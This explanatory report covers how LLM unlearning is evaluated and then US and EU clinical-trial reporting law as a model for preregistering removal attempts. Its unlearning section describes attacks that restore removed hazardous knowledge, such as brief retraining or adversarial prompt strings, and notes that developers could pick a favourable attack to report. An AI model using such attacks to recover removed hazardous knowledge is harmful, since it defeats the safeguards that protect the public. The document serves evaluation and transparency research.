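Another choice is how far beyond the forget set to test. For example, if a developer removes a novel, should the model also get worse at fan fiction based on it? In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test for such related material. They trained the original model further on the forget set and looked for new sentences to which it then assigned a higher probability, which suggests that it had learned something relevant to them. They then altered these sentences to be as different as possible from the forget set in the model's internal representations, and kept about 100 that were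 still fluent.

The researchers made 18 unlearned models, from three language models, three forget sets and two methods, and scored each with seven measures. In 77 of these 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average score on the related sentences differed from the score on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. The frequency of this gap varied a lot by subject, from 38 of 42 comparisons for a fantasy novel to 22 of 42 for hazardous biology and 17 of 42 for toxic comments. In 68 of the 77 cases, the related sentences appeared less forgotten than the forget set, and in the other nine they appeared more forgotten. When the researchers repeated one removal of the novel with four different seeds, the gap appeared every time, so it wasn't an accident of one run.

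Jia and colleagues searched for sentences likely to expose a disagreement, so the 61.1% figure shouldn't be read as the failure rate for ordinary related text. Someone removing personal data might not need a model to forget such sentences. But a developer that removes a novel for copyright reasons could report a much better result by testing only the novel's own sentences.

### Attacks that bring the knowledge back

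The tests so far take the unlearned model as it is. Attacks, such as adversarial prompts and relearning tests, try to recover the removed knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki and colleagues, 2024). After unlearning with RMU, a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training it on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%, recovering 94% of what it had lost. Five samples of permitted material can hardly have taught it the answers to well over a thousand questions on hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. A developer that tested the model only before this retraining would have reported a successful removal.

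That experiment is now two years old, and developers have newer methods, including some designed to resist retraining. Most of those did better in the tests that Fan and colleagues ran on all 12 methods, but the choice of attack still mattered. NPO and its relatives generally held up better than RMU when the unlearned models were trained for 100 steps on the forget set. RMU could do better than NPO when the models were trained on unrelated tasks instead, such as school maths and judging the tone of film reviews. A developer using either method could therefore run only the attack that its method resists better, and truthfully report that its model had withstood further training.

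Even with the method and attack fixed, different material can give opposite results. When the same researchers compressed NPO models to four bits per weight, the score for remaining knowledge on a benchmark built from books rose from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100, but accuracy on the WMDP questions stayed at 28%.

### Attacks that teach the answers

An attack can also make removal look less successful than it was, by adding information to the model that the tester mistakes for information unlearning failed to remove. Feng and colleagues looked for this problem in both kinds of attack.

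To study training attacks, researchers used a model released before TOFU existed, so it had no information about TOFU's invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them and tested it on others. Learning about one invented person shouldn't help with questions about a different one, but accuracy rose significantly. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave the answers away. A developer that had really removed knowledge of some of these authors from a model could fail a relearning test for the same reason.

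They examined a prompt attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) to put in front of every question, and estimated that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information. The attacked model got about 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions right. Specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. The calculation is weak evidence by itself that it did, since the search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the answers to the rest.

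Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a copy of a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy to find an attack string. When they put the string in front of the same questions for the original model, which had not seen the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so the string can't have restored removed knowledge. It might have supplied answers or helped the model make better use of what it already knew. Either way, a tester who saw the same rise in a model that had undergone unlearning could wrongly conclude that the removal had failed.

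The scoring method can also change the conclusion. In one attack on an unlearned model, the researchers recorded 53.9% accuracy when they scored the letter, A to D, to which the model gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when they had it write out its answer. They found a similar split for training attacks on NPO models, which seemed to regain the knowledge when scored by letter but not when scored by the text of each option. Training attacks also needed fewer samples when their format matched the one used for unlearning, so an attacker who knew how the developer had removed the knowledge would appear to recover it faster.

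None of this explains away the RMU model's recovery after five samples. The smallest training set in Feng and colleagues' experiment was 20 times as large and came from a different benchmark. But their results do give developers a legitimate reason to question an attack, which makes selective reporting harder to spot. Running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge, as Dorna and colleagues did with r, would usually show whether the objection is fair. When no such model exists, developers can best protect themselves against suspicion by naming the attack and the scoring method before running it.

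### Do developers report selectively?

These experiments show that developers have plenty of room to choose among runs, measures and attacks. The evidence on whether they use that room to make failed removals look successful is much weaker.

Published papers often report a narrow set of results, but usually openly and for ordinary reasons. Fan and colleagues list how researchers had previously evaluated the 12 methods. Seven had results for forgetting on WMDP, all from multiple-choice scores alone. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions, so this is to be expected whether or not the researchers had also tried free-form answers and disliked the results.

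Researchers also commonly tune a method on the same scores that they later report. Chen and colleagues state that they chose each method's checkpoint by its results on the evaluation data in their main table. Dorna and colleagues tuned on forgetting and usefulness, which also count towards their final ranking, and they defend the practice. In most of machine learning, a model has to work on data it hasn't seen, so tuning on the test data is cheating. In unlearning, the forget set is what the developer has to remove, so checking it repeatedly is part of the job. That is a fair reason to use the forget set to guide the work, but the chosen run may still have a lucky score.

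Even careful disclosure can leave the number of attempts unclear. Dorna and colleagues released all their unlearned models, which is far more than most developers do, and reported 27 tuning trials for each method. The settings they list make 27 combinations for five of the eight methods, but only 20 for two others and apparently 24 for SimNPO, the overall winner. The explanation may be simple, such as a few extra runs missing from the list.

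Some researchers volunteer their failures. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes eight months of work and hundreds of small experiments. Almost every method appeared to work at first, as the model became bad at predicting the forget set, but further training typically restored the knowledge almost at once. The researchers list about 20 approaches that failed, fell short or lost out to something simpler, so that others needn't repeat them. They also report that their final method beat the best existing one they had tested by 40%.

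The list doesn't give the number of experiments or a result for each one, though, so a reader can't work out how much of the 40% might come from having picked the best of hundreds. In the discussion below the post, a commenter objected that one graph came from a setting in which the model had become much less capable overall. The researcher replied that the setting made for a quick comparison, and admitted to still being unsure, at the end of the project, whether to compare methods at equal compute, equal damage or equal forgetting. There is no sign of bad faith, but each option could favour a different method.

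All of these examples come from research papers and posts, whose writers gain some credit for openness. Companies that remove knowledge from models they sell have more reason to present a single clean result, but this does not show that they do so. Direct evidence would require comparing all the attempts a company made with the ones it published. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's unreleased variants before Llama 4 because Meta had tested them on a public site run by someone else. Developers normally run removal attempts on their own computers, where outsiders cannot count the abandoned runs.

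## What must clinical trials report under US law, and do they?

A drug company or university could once run a clinical trial, dislike the result and leave no public record that the trial had happened. US law now makes many of them register their trials in a public database and post the results, good or bad. This law is the nearest large precedent for the duties that preregistration would place on AI developers. Most of the trials it covers eventually have results in the database. But in 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, found no results for about three in ten, and it had not fined anyone for failing to post them.

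### From a patients' directory to a legal duty

The first US law on trial registration, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, ordered the government to build a public list of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, mainly so that patients could find trials to join. The list, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and the National Library of Medicine still maintains it. The law did not require sponsors (the companies, universities or individuals that initiate trials) to post results there.

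Medical journals then gave sponsors a stronger reason to register. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in 2004 that its members would publish trials only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. The condition applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005. Zarin and colleagues (2005), who worked on the registry, counted 13,153 registered trials in May of that year and 22,714 in October. But the editors had no power over sponsors that didn't want to publish, which might well include those with bad results.

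Congress went further in section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which required sponsors to register a wider range of trials and to post results. The detailed rule did not take effect until 18 January 2017, and sponsors had until 18 April to comply, according to the registry's *Final Rule (42 CFR Part 11) Information*.

### Which trials the law covers

The duties apply to an "applicable clinical trial". The current definition appears in the eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), the rule's entry in the government's online collection of federal regulations. A drug trial that began on or after 18 January 2017 qualifies if it meets four conditions:

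1. It is interventional, which means that researchers assign people to a treatment under a written plan instead of just observing them.
2. It is not a phase 1 trial.
3. It studies a drug or biological product that the FDA regulates.
4. It has a link to the United States. It may have a site there, use a product made there and exported for the trial, or have an investigational new drug number, which the FDA gives to sponsors that apply to test an unapproved drug.

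A trial without a comparison group can still qualify, because under the rule any trial with at least one group of patients and a pre-specified outcome is controlled. According to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it doesn't matter who sponsors or funds the trial. The test for medical devices is similar, excluding small feasibility studies but including some FDA-ordered monitoring of devices already in use in children.

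The most important gap is the exemption for phase 1 trials, which are usually the first to test a drug in people and mainly examine safety and dosage. A company can give a new drug to volunteers, learn that it is harmful or useless, and abandon it with no duty under FDAAA to register the trial or post the results. The closest equivalent in knowledge removal is a pilot run. A registry for removal attempts that copied this exemption would miss the stage at which engineers discard most of the methods that fail.

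The law therefore covers a small part of medical research. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, report that the registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024. In a preliminary FDA analysis, fewer than 15% of the studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be covered by the law. Observational studies, trials of behavioural treatments and phase 1 drug trials make up much of the rest.

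### What sponsors must register, and when

Each trial has exactly one "responsible party", normally the sponsor, who answers for its entry. The sponsor can hand the job to the lead researcher only if that person runs the trial, controls the data and has the right to publish the results.

The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, so FDAAA doesn't strictly require preregistration. The journal editors' condition is stricter. The three weeks rarely matter in medicine, where a trial may take months or years to produce its main result. But an unlearning run can finish in hours, so the same grace period would let a developer run an attempt and test the model before registering its criteria for success.

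The rule lists 41 items of information, some of which apply only to certain trials. They include the treatment, the study design, the planned number of participants, the criteria for taking part and the expected completion date. The responsible party must name each primary and secondary outcome and state how and when it is measured. For a blood-pressure drug, an outcome might be the change in systolic pressure, in millimetres of mercury, 12 weeks after treatment starts.

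That would be enough to show whether the sponsor later reported a different outcome, but not how large a change the sponsor planned to treat as success, because the required description of an outcome contains no threshold. The sponsor also doesn't have to submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan until it submits the results, so before then outsiders may know which measure matters but not how the sponsor plans to analyse it. The sponsor may black out trade secrets and confidential commercial information in those documents.

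Sponsors can change an entry after registering it. They must update most of the information at least once a year, and if they stop a trial early, they have 30 days to update its status and explain why. The registry keeps every earlier version public, so if a sponsor replaces its primary outcome halfway through a trial, readers can still see the original.

For drug trials, the registry publishes the entry within 30 days of receiving it. Entries for trials of devices that the FDA has never approved or cleared stay confidential until the device reaches the market, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier publication. If the sponsor has to submit results before then, it must resubmit most of the registration details with them, including the outcomes, and the registry publishes everything together. An AI developer worried about revealing its methods might prefer the device arrangement, in which the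 regulator holds a dated plan and the public sees the information later.

### What sponsors must report

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is when researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. The same deadline applies if the sponsor stops the trial early. Otherwise, a sponsor could avoid reporting a disappointing trial by ending it.

The sponsor must report how many people started and completed the trial in each group, their basic characteristics and the data for every primary and secondary outcome. It must label each outcome as primary, secondary, otherwise pre-specified or post hoc (chosen afterwards). It must also provide three tables, covering deaths, serious adverse events and the more common of the other adverse events. Finally, it must disclose any agreement that limits what an outside lead researcher may say about the results.

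Sponsors of trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent must state the equivalence margin and the power calculation, which estimates how likely the trial was to detect the effect it was testing for. Removal tests need the same information when they are meant to show that a model does not differ from one without the knowledge. FDAAA requires this information only with the results, so a reader has to check the dated protocol to see whether the sponsor fixed the margin in advance.

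Sponsors of unapproved products can delay reporting results by certifying, before the one-year deadline, that they intend to continue developing the product and are seeking, or may later seek, FDA approval. The results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the product, or 30 days after the sponsor has withdrawn its application and left it withdrawn for 210 days, but no later than two years after the certification.

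Suppose a company collects the last primary-outcome data for an unapproved drug on 1 June 2025. Its results are normally due by 1 June 2026. If it files a certificate on 31 May 2026, it can delay reporting until 31 May 2028, almost three years after the data were complete.

Manufacturers that want approval for a new use of an existing product can get a similar delay. A manufacturer that takes it must file certificates for every trial of that use that its application must include, so it can't hold back only some of them. Any responsible party can also ask for an extension for "good cause", more than once if necessary. In extraordinary circumstances, the government can grant a waiver on grounds of public health or national security, but it must then mark the waiver on the trial's entry and explain it to Congress.

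### The trials that fell before the cut-off

The 2017 rule extended the duty to post results to products that the FDA had not approved. But the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, took the view that a sponsor never had to post results if its trial had ended before 18 January 2017 and the product was unapproved at that time, even if the FDA approved it later. Companies run trials to win approval, so this excused many of the studies doctors would want to rely on.

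Charles Seife, a journalist, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, challenged this reading in court. In February 2020 a federal court in New York ruled in *Seife v. HHS* that FDAAA required results from these trials once the product was approved. Entries that had previously complied could now count as noncompliant, according to Certara's *New FDA Guidance on Penalties Relating to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

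The ruling did not change the requirements for products that were never approved. Under the rule, their trials must report results only if the primary completion date was 18 January 2017 or later. A company that abandoned a drug after it failed in a 2012 trial generally still has no duty under FDAAA to post the results. The published record of that decade therefore favours drugs that succeeded, even if every sponsor obeyed the law.

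### The penalties on paper

FDAAA gives the government several ways to press for compliance. The first is a certification requirement. When a company applies to the FDA to market a drug or device, it must include a certificate that it has met the registry's requirements. Omitting the certificate or knowingly signing a false one is illegal. The company has some incentive to comply at this stage because it needs the FDA's permission to sell its product. But a company that has abandoned a drug never files an application, so this requirement doesn't push it to report its results.

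The law also enforces reporting through grants. If HHS funds a trial, the grant forms must include a certification that the responsible party has submitted everything required. If the department cannot verify this, it must withhold the remaining money or future grants, after giving the grantee 30 days to fix the omission.

When a sponsor fails to report required information, the FDA first sends a preliminary notice, or pre-notice. *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (Clinical Research News, 2020) explains that the agency reviews the entry again after 30 days. If the information is still missing, the FDA publishes a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which allows another 30 days. It decides whether to seek a fine only after that second deadline. The maximum is $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each further day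 that the sponsor leaves them uncorrected. A sponsor that did not comply for a year after the second deadline could owe about $3.7 million. The government can also seek an injunction or bring a criminal prosecution.

### How many trials have results?

Because the registry is public, outsiders can calculate which trials are overdue. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) was the first large count and covered the years before the detailed rule. It examined 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were highly likely to fall under FDAAA. Of these, 13.4% had posted results within a year, and 38.3% had done so by September 2013. Some of the others had lawful reasons for delay, so the figures understate compliance.

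DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured compliance again under the new rule, in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Of 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, 40.9% had submitted results on time and 63.8% had submitted them at all. The median trial took 424 days to report results, about two months longer than the law allows.

Their group at the University of Oxford also built the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. According to the site, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, they built it because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance. The site also adds up the fines the government could have imposed. In February 2024, it showed that 16,135 of 20,855 trials had reported results, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter about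 drug safety.

In April 2026, the FDA reported from an internal analysis that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results on the registry (FDA, 2026). The analysis covered interventional studies that were past their deadline, with a link to the United States and an FDA-regulated product. It excluded phase 1 trials and device feasibility studies.

| Count | Trials due | Results on time | Results at any time |
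|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, trials ending 2008–2012 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| TrialsTracker, February 2024 | 20,855 | – | 77.4% |
| FDA, April 2026 | – | – | 70.4% |

Reporting clearly improved after 2012. The fall from 77.4% to 70.4% is weak evidence that compliance has worsened since 2024, because the last two rows may not describe the same kinds of trial. The tracker follows trials whose results were due after January 2018. The FDA's announcement gives no starting date, so its group may include older trials with worse records. Califf and colleagues explain that the FDA also consults confidential protocols and unpublished entries, which outsiders cannot see, when it decides whether the law covers a trial.

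A figure of about 70% also overstates how well sponsors comply, since it includes results that arrived years late. It covers only registered trials, so if a sponsor broke the law by never registering a trial, neither the tracker nor a search of the registry would reveal it.

### Why results go missing

In the FDA's announcement, Commissioner Marty Makary said that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often", and mentioned the effect of trial results on share prices. But the 29.6% figure counts missing results of every kind, and doesn't show how many were unfavourable or why the sponsors failed to post them.

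Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers whose firm represents trial sponsors, accept in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that some sponsors may hide bad results. But they say that in their experience, results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. Sometimes the company no longer exists. Their work for sponsors gives them an obvious reason to prefer this account. Califf and colleagues cite interviews with trial staff that similarly found the main difficulty was confusion about the requirements and submission methods.

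The differences between sponsors also suggest that hiding bad news is only part of the reason results go unreported. Universities generally have less money at stake in a drug than its manufacturer does, yet they tend to report less. In Anderson and colleagues' sample, 17% of industry-funded trials had results within a year, compared with 8% of those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Califf and colleagues say that academic sponsors are improving but still lag behind industry. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) shows a wider gap in France, where registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector ones.

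Companies often employ staff to deal with regulators, while a university researcher may handle a registry entry alone and then move to another post, which probably explains part of the gap. A company with 69% compliance could still be choosing carefully which results to leave out. Frequent accidental omissions in a registry would also make deliberate ones easier to excuse.

Compliance may be better where the regulator has asked for a particular study. *Study*, a July 2026 news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA assigns when it approves a drug. Sponsors had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and most of the results were public. The standard was looser than FDAAA's, since publication outside the registry also counted. Still, these sponsors had a product on the market and a regulator that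 knew which studies to expect. Developers that promise a regulator to remove something specific from a model would be in a similar position, unlike those making unannounced attempts.

### Two hundred and thirty-two warnings and no fines

The FDA has used its powers sparingly. Ramachandran and colleagues found 58 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2021, according to RAPS. Fifty-seven concerned missing trial information and only one a missing registration. This may be because nearly everyone registers, or because the agency mostly looks for gaps in existing entries.

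The pace has since increased. The total reached 149 by March 2024, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, and 232 by 24 April 2026, according to Wicks and Clissold, which is about 40 a year between those dates. At that rate, with one trial per notice, the agency would need about 75 years to cover 3,000 trials.

Formal notices are much rarer. In July 2026, the FDA's page of *ClinicalTrials.gov* notices and penalties listed eight and showed no amount in the column for fines. The first went to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. Acceleron had completed its trial in June 2017, so the results would normally have been due in June 2018. The FDA didn't send a pre-notice until July 2020, and the company ignored it.

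The list includes response letters for six of the eight cases, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. The dates don't show when each sponsor corrected its entry, and some may have done it within the 30 days allowed. According to a RAPS article on the penalty guidance, the FDA "generally intends" to seek a fine if a sponsor takes no action by then.

On 25 November 2026, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency had sent two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. The term "noncompliance letters" could describe either preliminary or formal notices, so these two don't necessarily raise the count of formal notices to ten.

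In February 2023 the North American branch of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), which campaigns for access to medicines, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to impose fines where appropriate. The FDA (2024) replied a year later that it took its enforcement role seriously. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused the request for fines, saying the decision was within its discretion.

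Califf and colleagues defend this approach. Califf is a former FDA commissioner and wrote the article with agency staff, so it is in effect the FDA's own defence. They say that the FDA must gather evidence that the law covers a trial before it can act, that it has to divide its resources among several inspection programmes, and that it gives priority to cases with the greatest effect on public health or participants' safety. They worry that criticism of the FDA distracts from what universities, companies and funders could do, especially for the majority of studies that FDAAA doesn't cover.

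Both sides agree that notices work. Califf and colleagues call the sequence of notices "very effective" for the trials that receive them, and UAEM says that formal notices have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. If so, the main weakness is that the FDA sends too few notices, rather than the lack of fines. But the FDA chose which sponsors to pursue, and others might be less willing to comply. If notices became routine, sponsors might also take them less seriously, knowing that the agency has never fined anyone.

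On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not finished the registry's quality checks. It described the messages as an extra step before any formal action and asked for voluntary compliance. The messages covered many more trials than the FDA had covered in 13 years of pre-notices. It should become clearer whether reminders work without the threat of a notice as the tracker follows those trials.

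### Europe's newer law

The European Union has a similar reporting requirement and a similar problem. Its 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation came into force only in 2022. Sponsors of phase 2 to phase 4 drug trials must post their results on the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), a public registry run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to a letter to the EMA's board from the campaign group Health Action International (2026), results are due within 12 months of the end of a trial in adults and within six months for one in children, unless the sponsor obtained an extension in advance. Sponsors must provide both a scientific summary and one that a layperson can understand.

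The first study of compliance covered 234 trials whose results were due. Bruckner, in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, reports that 116 (just under half) met the deadline, 20 reported late and 98 had no substantive results. In total, 58% had reported.

Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what the study counted as failures, including summaries with no data on the primary outcome, data that the sponsor had blacked out, and scientific summaries without a lay version. The US counts don't require a lay version, so the European standard was tougher in that respect.

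Europe has started at roughly the same level as the US did. In DeVito and colleagues' early count under the US rule, 41% of trials had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. That count is a fairer comparison for Europe than the FDA's higher figure of 70%, because European sponsors have had less time to catch up on overdue results.

Enforcement is more scattered because national regulators are responsible for it. Thirty countries use the registry, according to TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, and their possible fines vary. An earlier TranspariMED survey, reported by RAPS, found legal frameworks for results reporting in seven of the countries it examined. Three countries had not yet set a penalty. Most of the others had maximum fines of €25,000 to €50,000, and Belgium's was €250,000. A large drug company could pay any of these more easily than a fine that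 grows by $10,000 a day.

In June 2026, Health Action International and 19 other groups asked the EMA's board to discuss the missing results at its October meeting. In their reply, the EMA and its partners described a campaign to get sponsors to submit good data on time, and said they were considering measures that had already increased reporting on EudraCT, the older European registry. The survey that RAPS described had found that reporting improved after national regulators contacted the sponsors of trials that the EMA had listed as overdue.

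Citeline's *CTIS Results in the Spotlight* says that the EMA now emails sponsors when their results fall due, has given national regulators better tools for monitoring them, and will include results submission rates in its public quarterly reports by the end of 2026. In the United States, university researchers had to compile such figures because there were no regular official ones. Prescrire reports that the public hospitals of Greater Paris aim to post the results of all the trials they fund on the European and US registries by 2028.

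## Did trial registration stop buried failures and switched outcomes?

Supporters of trial registration hoped it would stop sponsors from hiding the results of failed trials and from switching outcomes in the trials they published. Hidden failures became less common after registration spread, though it is hard to say how much registration contributed. Outcome switching stayed common. Registration let outsiders detect it, but few checked, and some leading journals refused to print corrections from those who did.

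### Buried failures before registration

To count buried trials, researchers need a list of trials that doesn't depend on publication. The FDA has such a list for the drugs it approves. A company must tell the agency about every trial it intends to use to support an application, including how it will collect and analyse the data, and must later submit the results. FDA reviewers then judge each trial by its planned primary outcome.

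*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these reviews with the journal articles on 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Of the 74 trials, which included 12,564 patients, the FDA judged 38 positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. The questionable trials had typically missed their primary outcome but done well on several secondary ones.

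Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared as if they were positive, and only three appeared as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while only 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files (38 of 74) were positive.

Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published effect was larger for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

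The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the failures or journals had rejected them. Buried failures and switched outcomes overlapped in the 11 trials published as positive. Each trial had failed on its planned primary outcome, which nine of the articles left out and two gave less prominence than a better result.

### What happened to failures after registration spread

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, and journals published all 15. Of the other 15, journals reported seven accurately and never published six. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article, which pooled their data and didn't use the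 planned method for handling patients who dropped out. These choices produced a statistically significant result, which the article reported in its abstract, but it didn't report that each trial had failed separately until the fifth page of the results.

In the follow-up, the share of non-positive trials reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The remaining problems all involved two of the drugs. Five of the seven trials of vilazodone were unpublished failures, which a later review article called "astonishingly unfavorable". Every trial of the two drugs approved in 2013 was reported accurately.

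Of the 30 trials the paper lists, 22 have a registry number, and all 22 were published in journals, including eight that the FDA had not judged positive. Of the eight trials without a registry number, six were unpublished. This fits the idea that sponsors find it harder to bury a trial once the public knows it exists. But the unregistered trials may be older, from a time when companies felt less pressure to register and publish. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role, but they also mention lawsuits over antidepressants, published criticism and public rankings of drug companies, so reporting might have improved without the rules.

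Phillips, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration*, applied the same method to a larger group of 183 trials, which supported the approval of 30 heart and diabetes drugs between 2005 and 2014. They compared trials that reached their primary completion date before FDAAA took effect in December 2007 with those that reached it later. The share registered rose from 70% (73 of 105) to 100% (78 of 78), and the share published rose from 89% to 97%. Among published trials, the share whose conclusion agreed with the FDA reviewer's rose from 84% to 97%.

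The law may not account for all of this improvement, because the trials had changed too. The FDA judged 76% of the earlier trials positive and 91% of the later ones, so sponsors had fewer failures to bury. Before the law, 95% of positive trials and 68% of the others reached a journal. If sponsors had kept publishing each kind at those rates, the overall publication rate would still have risen from 89% to about 93%, nearly half of the actual increase. The same calculation for agreement with the FDA gives a rise from 84% to about 92%, more than half of the actual increase.

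It is therefore better to look only at the trials that the FDA did not judge positive:

| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | Number | Unpublished | Published as more positive | Published accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
| Newer antidepressants | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Heart and diabetes drugs, before FDAAA | 25 | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| Heart and diabetes drugs, after FDAAA | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

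Both pairs of rows show an improvement, but the last row contains only seven trials. If sponsors had still been leaving 32% of such trials unpublished, there would have been about a 7% chance that all seven were published. The increase in accurate reporting, from two in 25 to five in seven, is harder to attribute to chance. But Phillips and colleagues found that three drugs accounted for most of the earlier problems, so the change could reflect the practices of a few companies. The two later trials that were never published in a journal were both positive, so leaving them unpublished did not hide a failure.

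Neither comparison has a control group of similar trials from the same years that the law didn't cover. Marin dos Santos and Atallah (2015) include such a group in *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*. They followed registered trials of five best-selling antibody drugs for cancers and inflammatory diseases, and sorted them by completion date and by whether FDAAA required their results to be reported.

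| Trials completed | Number | In a journal | Results on the registry | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006, before FDAAA | 44 | 64% | 14% | 25% |
| 2008–2012, not covered | 87 | 70% | 36% | 14% |
| 2008–2012, covered | 57 | 84% | 70% | 5% |

The trials outside the law also improved, which suggests that part of the change would have happened anyway. The covered trials did even better. Their lead in registry results is far too large to be chance, but their lead in journal publication could be chance (p = 0.08). The two later groups may also differ in other ways, since the law exempts some kinds of trial. Like the compliance counts, the sample leaves out unregistered trials.

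The registry can also make a result public when no journal does. In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013) searched for articles on 594 randomised drug trials with results on the registry. They found none for half of the trials (297). Some articles may have come out later, but the typical trial without one had finished in 2009, about three years before the search.

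When a trial had both registry results and a published article, the registry results were often more complete. They gave the number of serious adverse events in each treatment group for 99% of 202 trials, compared with 63% for the articles. If a registry of unlearning attempts required developers to post results in a fixed form, failed attempts would become known even if no one thought them worth writing up.

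Studies that rely on FDA reviews cover only drugs that won approval, so they leave out the failed trials of drugs that companies abandoned. Sponsors have the least reason to publish those trials.

### How often researchers switched outcomes

To detect outcome switching, someone has to find the original plan. Before public registries, the plans were usually in the files of sponsors, regulators and ethics committees. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues got access to the paper files of two Danish ethics committees. They found articles on 102 of the randomised trials that the committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, and compared each article with the trial's protocol.

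Eighty-two of the trials named a primary outcome in the protocol, the article, or both. In 51 of these (62%), the two differed in an important way. Researchers had demoted a planned primary outcome in 26 trials and left one out altogether in 20. They had promoted a lesser outcome to primary in 12 trials and added a primary outcome that was not in the protocol in 11. Some trials had more than one of these changes. None of the articles disclosed them.

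The changes favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant results in 14. Eleven trials had a mixture, and in ten the researchers couldn't tell. Some protocols were vague, and a few changes may have had good practical reasons. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers sometimes want a non-significant result, for instance when the outcome is a side effect. The same applies to a developer who passes a removal test by finding no difference.

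The bias was clearer across all outcomes, primary and secondary. The odds that an article fully reported a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high if the result was statistically significant. The odds would differ by that much if, for example, articles fully reported 71% of significant results and 50% of the rest. For measures of harm, the odds were 4.7 times as high.

Asking the researchers did little to reveal unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered a questionnaire, 42 said at first that they had none, but the protocols and articles showed that all 42 had some.

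### Switching in registered trials

Once trial plans were in public registries, researchers soon began comparing them with the published articles. In 2008, three years after the medical editors' registration rule took effect, leading journals published 323 randomised trials in heart disease, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 had a registry entry that dated from before the end of the trial and clearly named a primary outcome. The published articles for 46 of these trials (31%) departed from the entry. In 19 of the 23 cases where the effect of the change could be judged, it favoured a statistically significant result.

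Ewart, Lausen and Millian found the same rate in *Undisclosed Changes in Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which covered 110 trials in five major medical journals. The primary outcome had changed in 31% of the trials, and at least one secondary outcome had changed in 70%.

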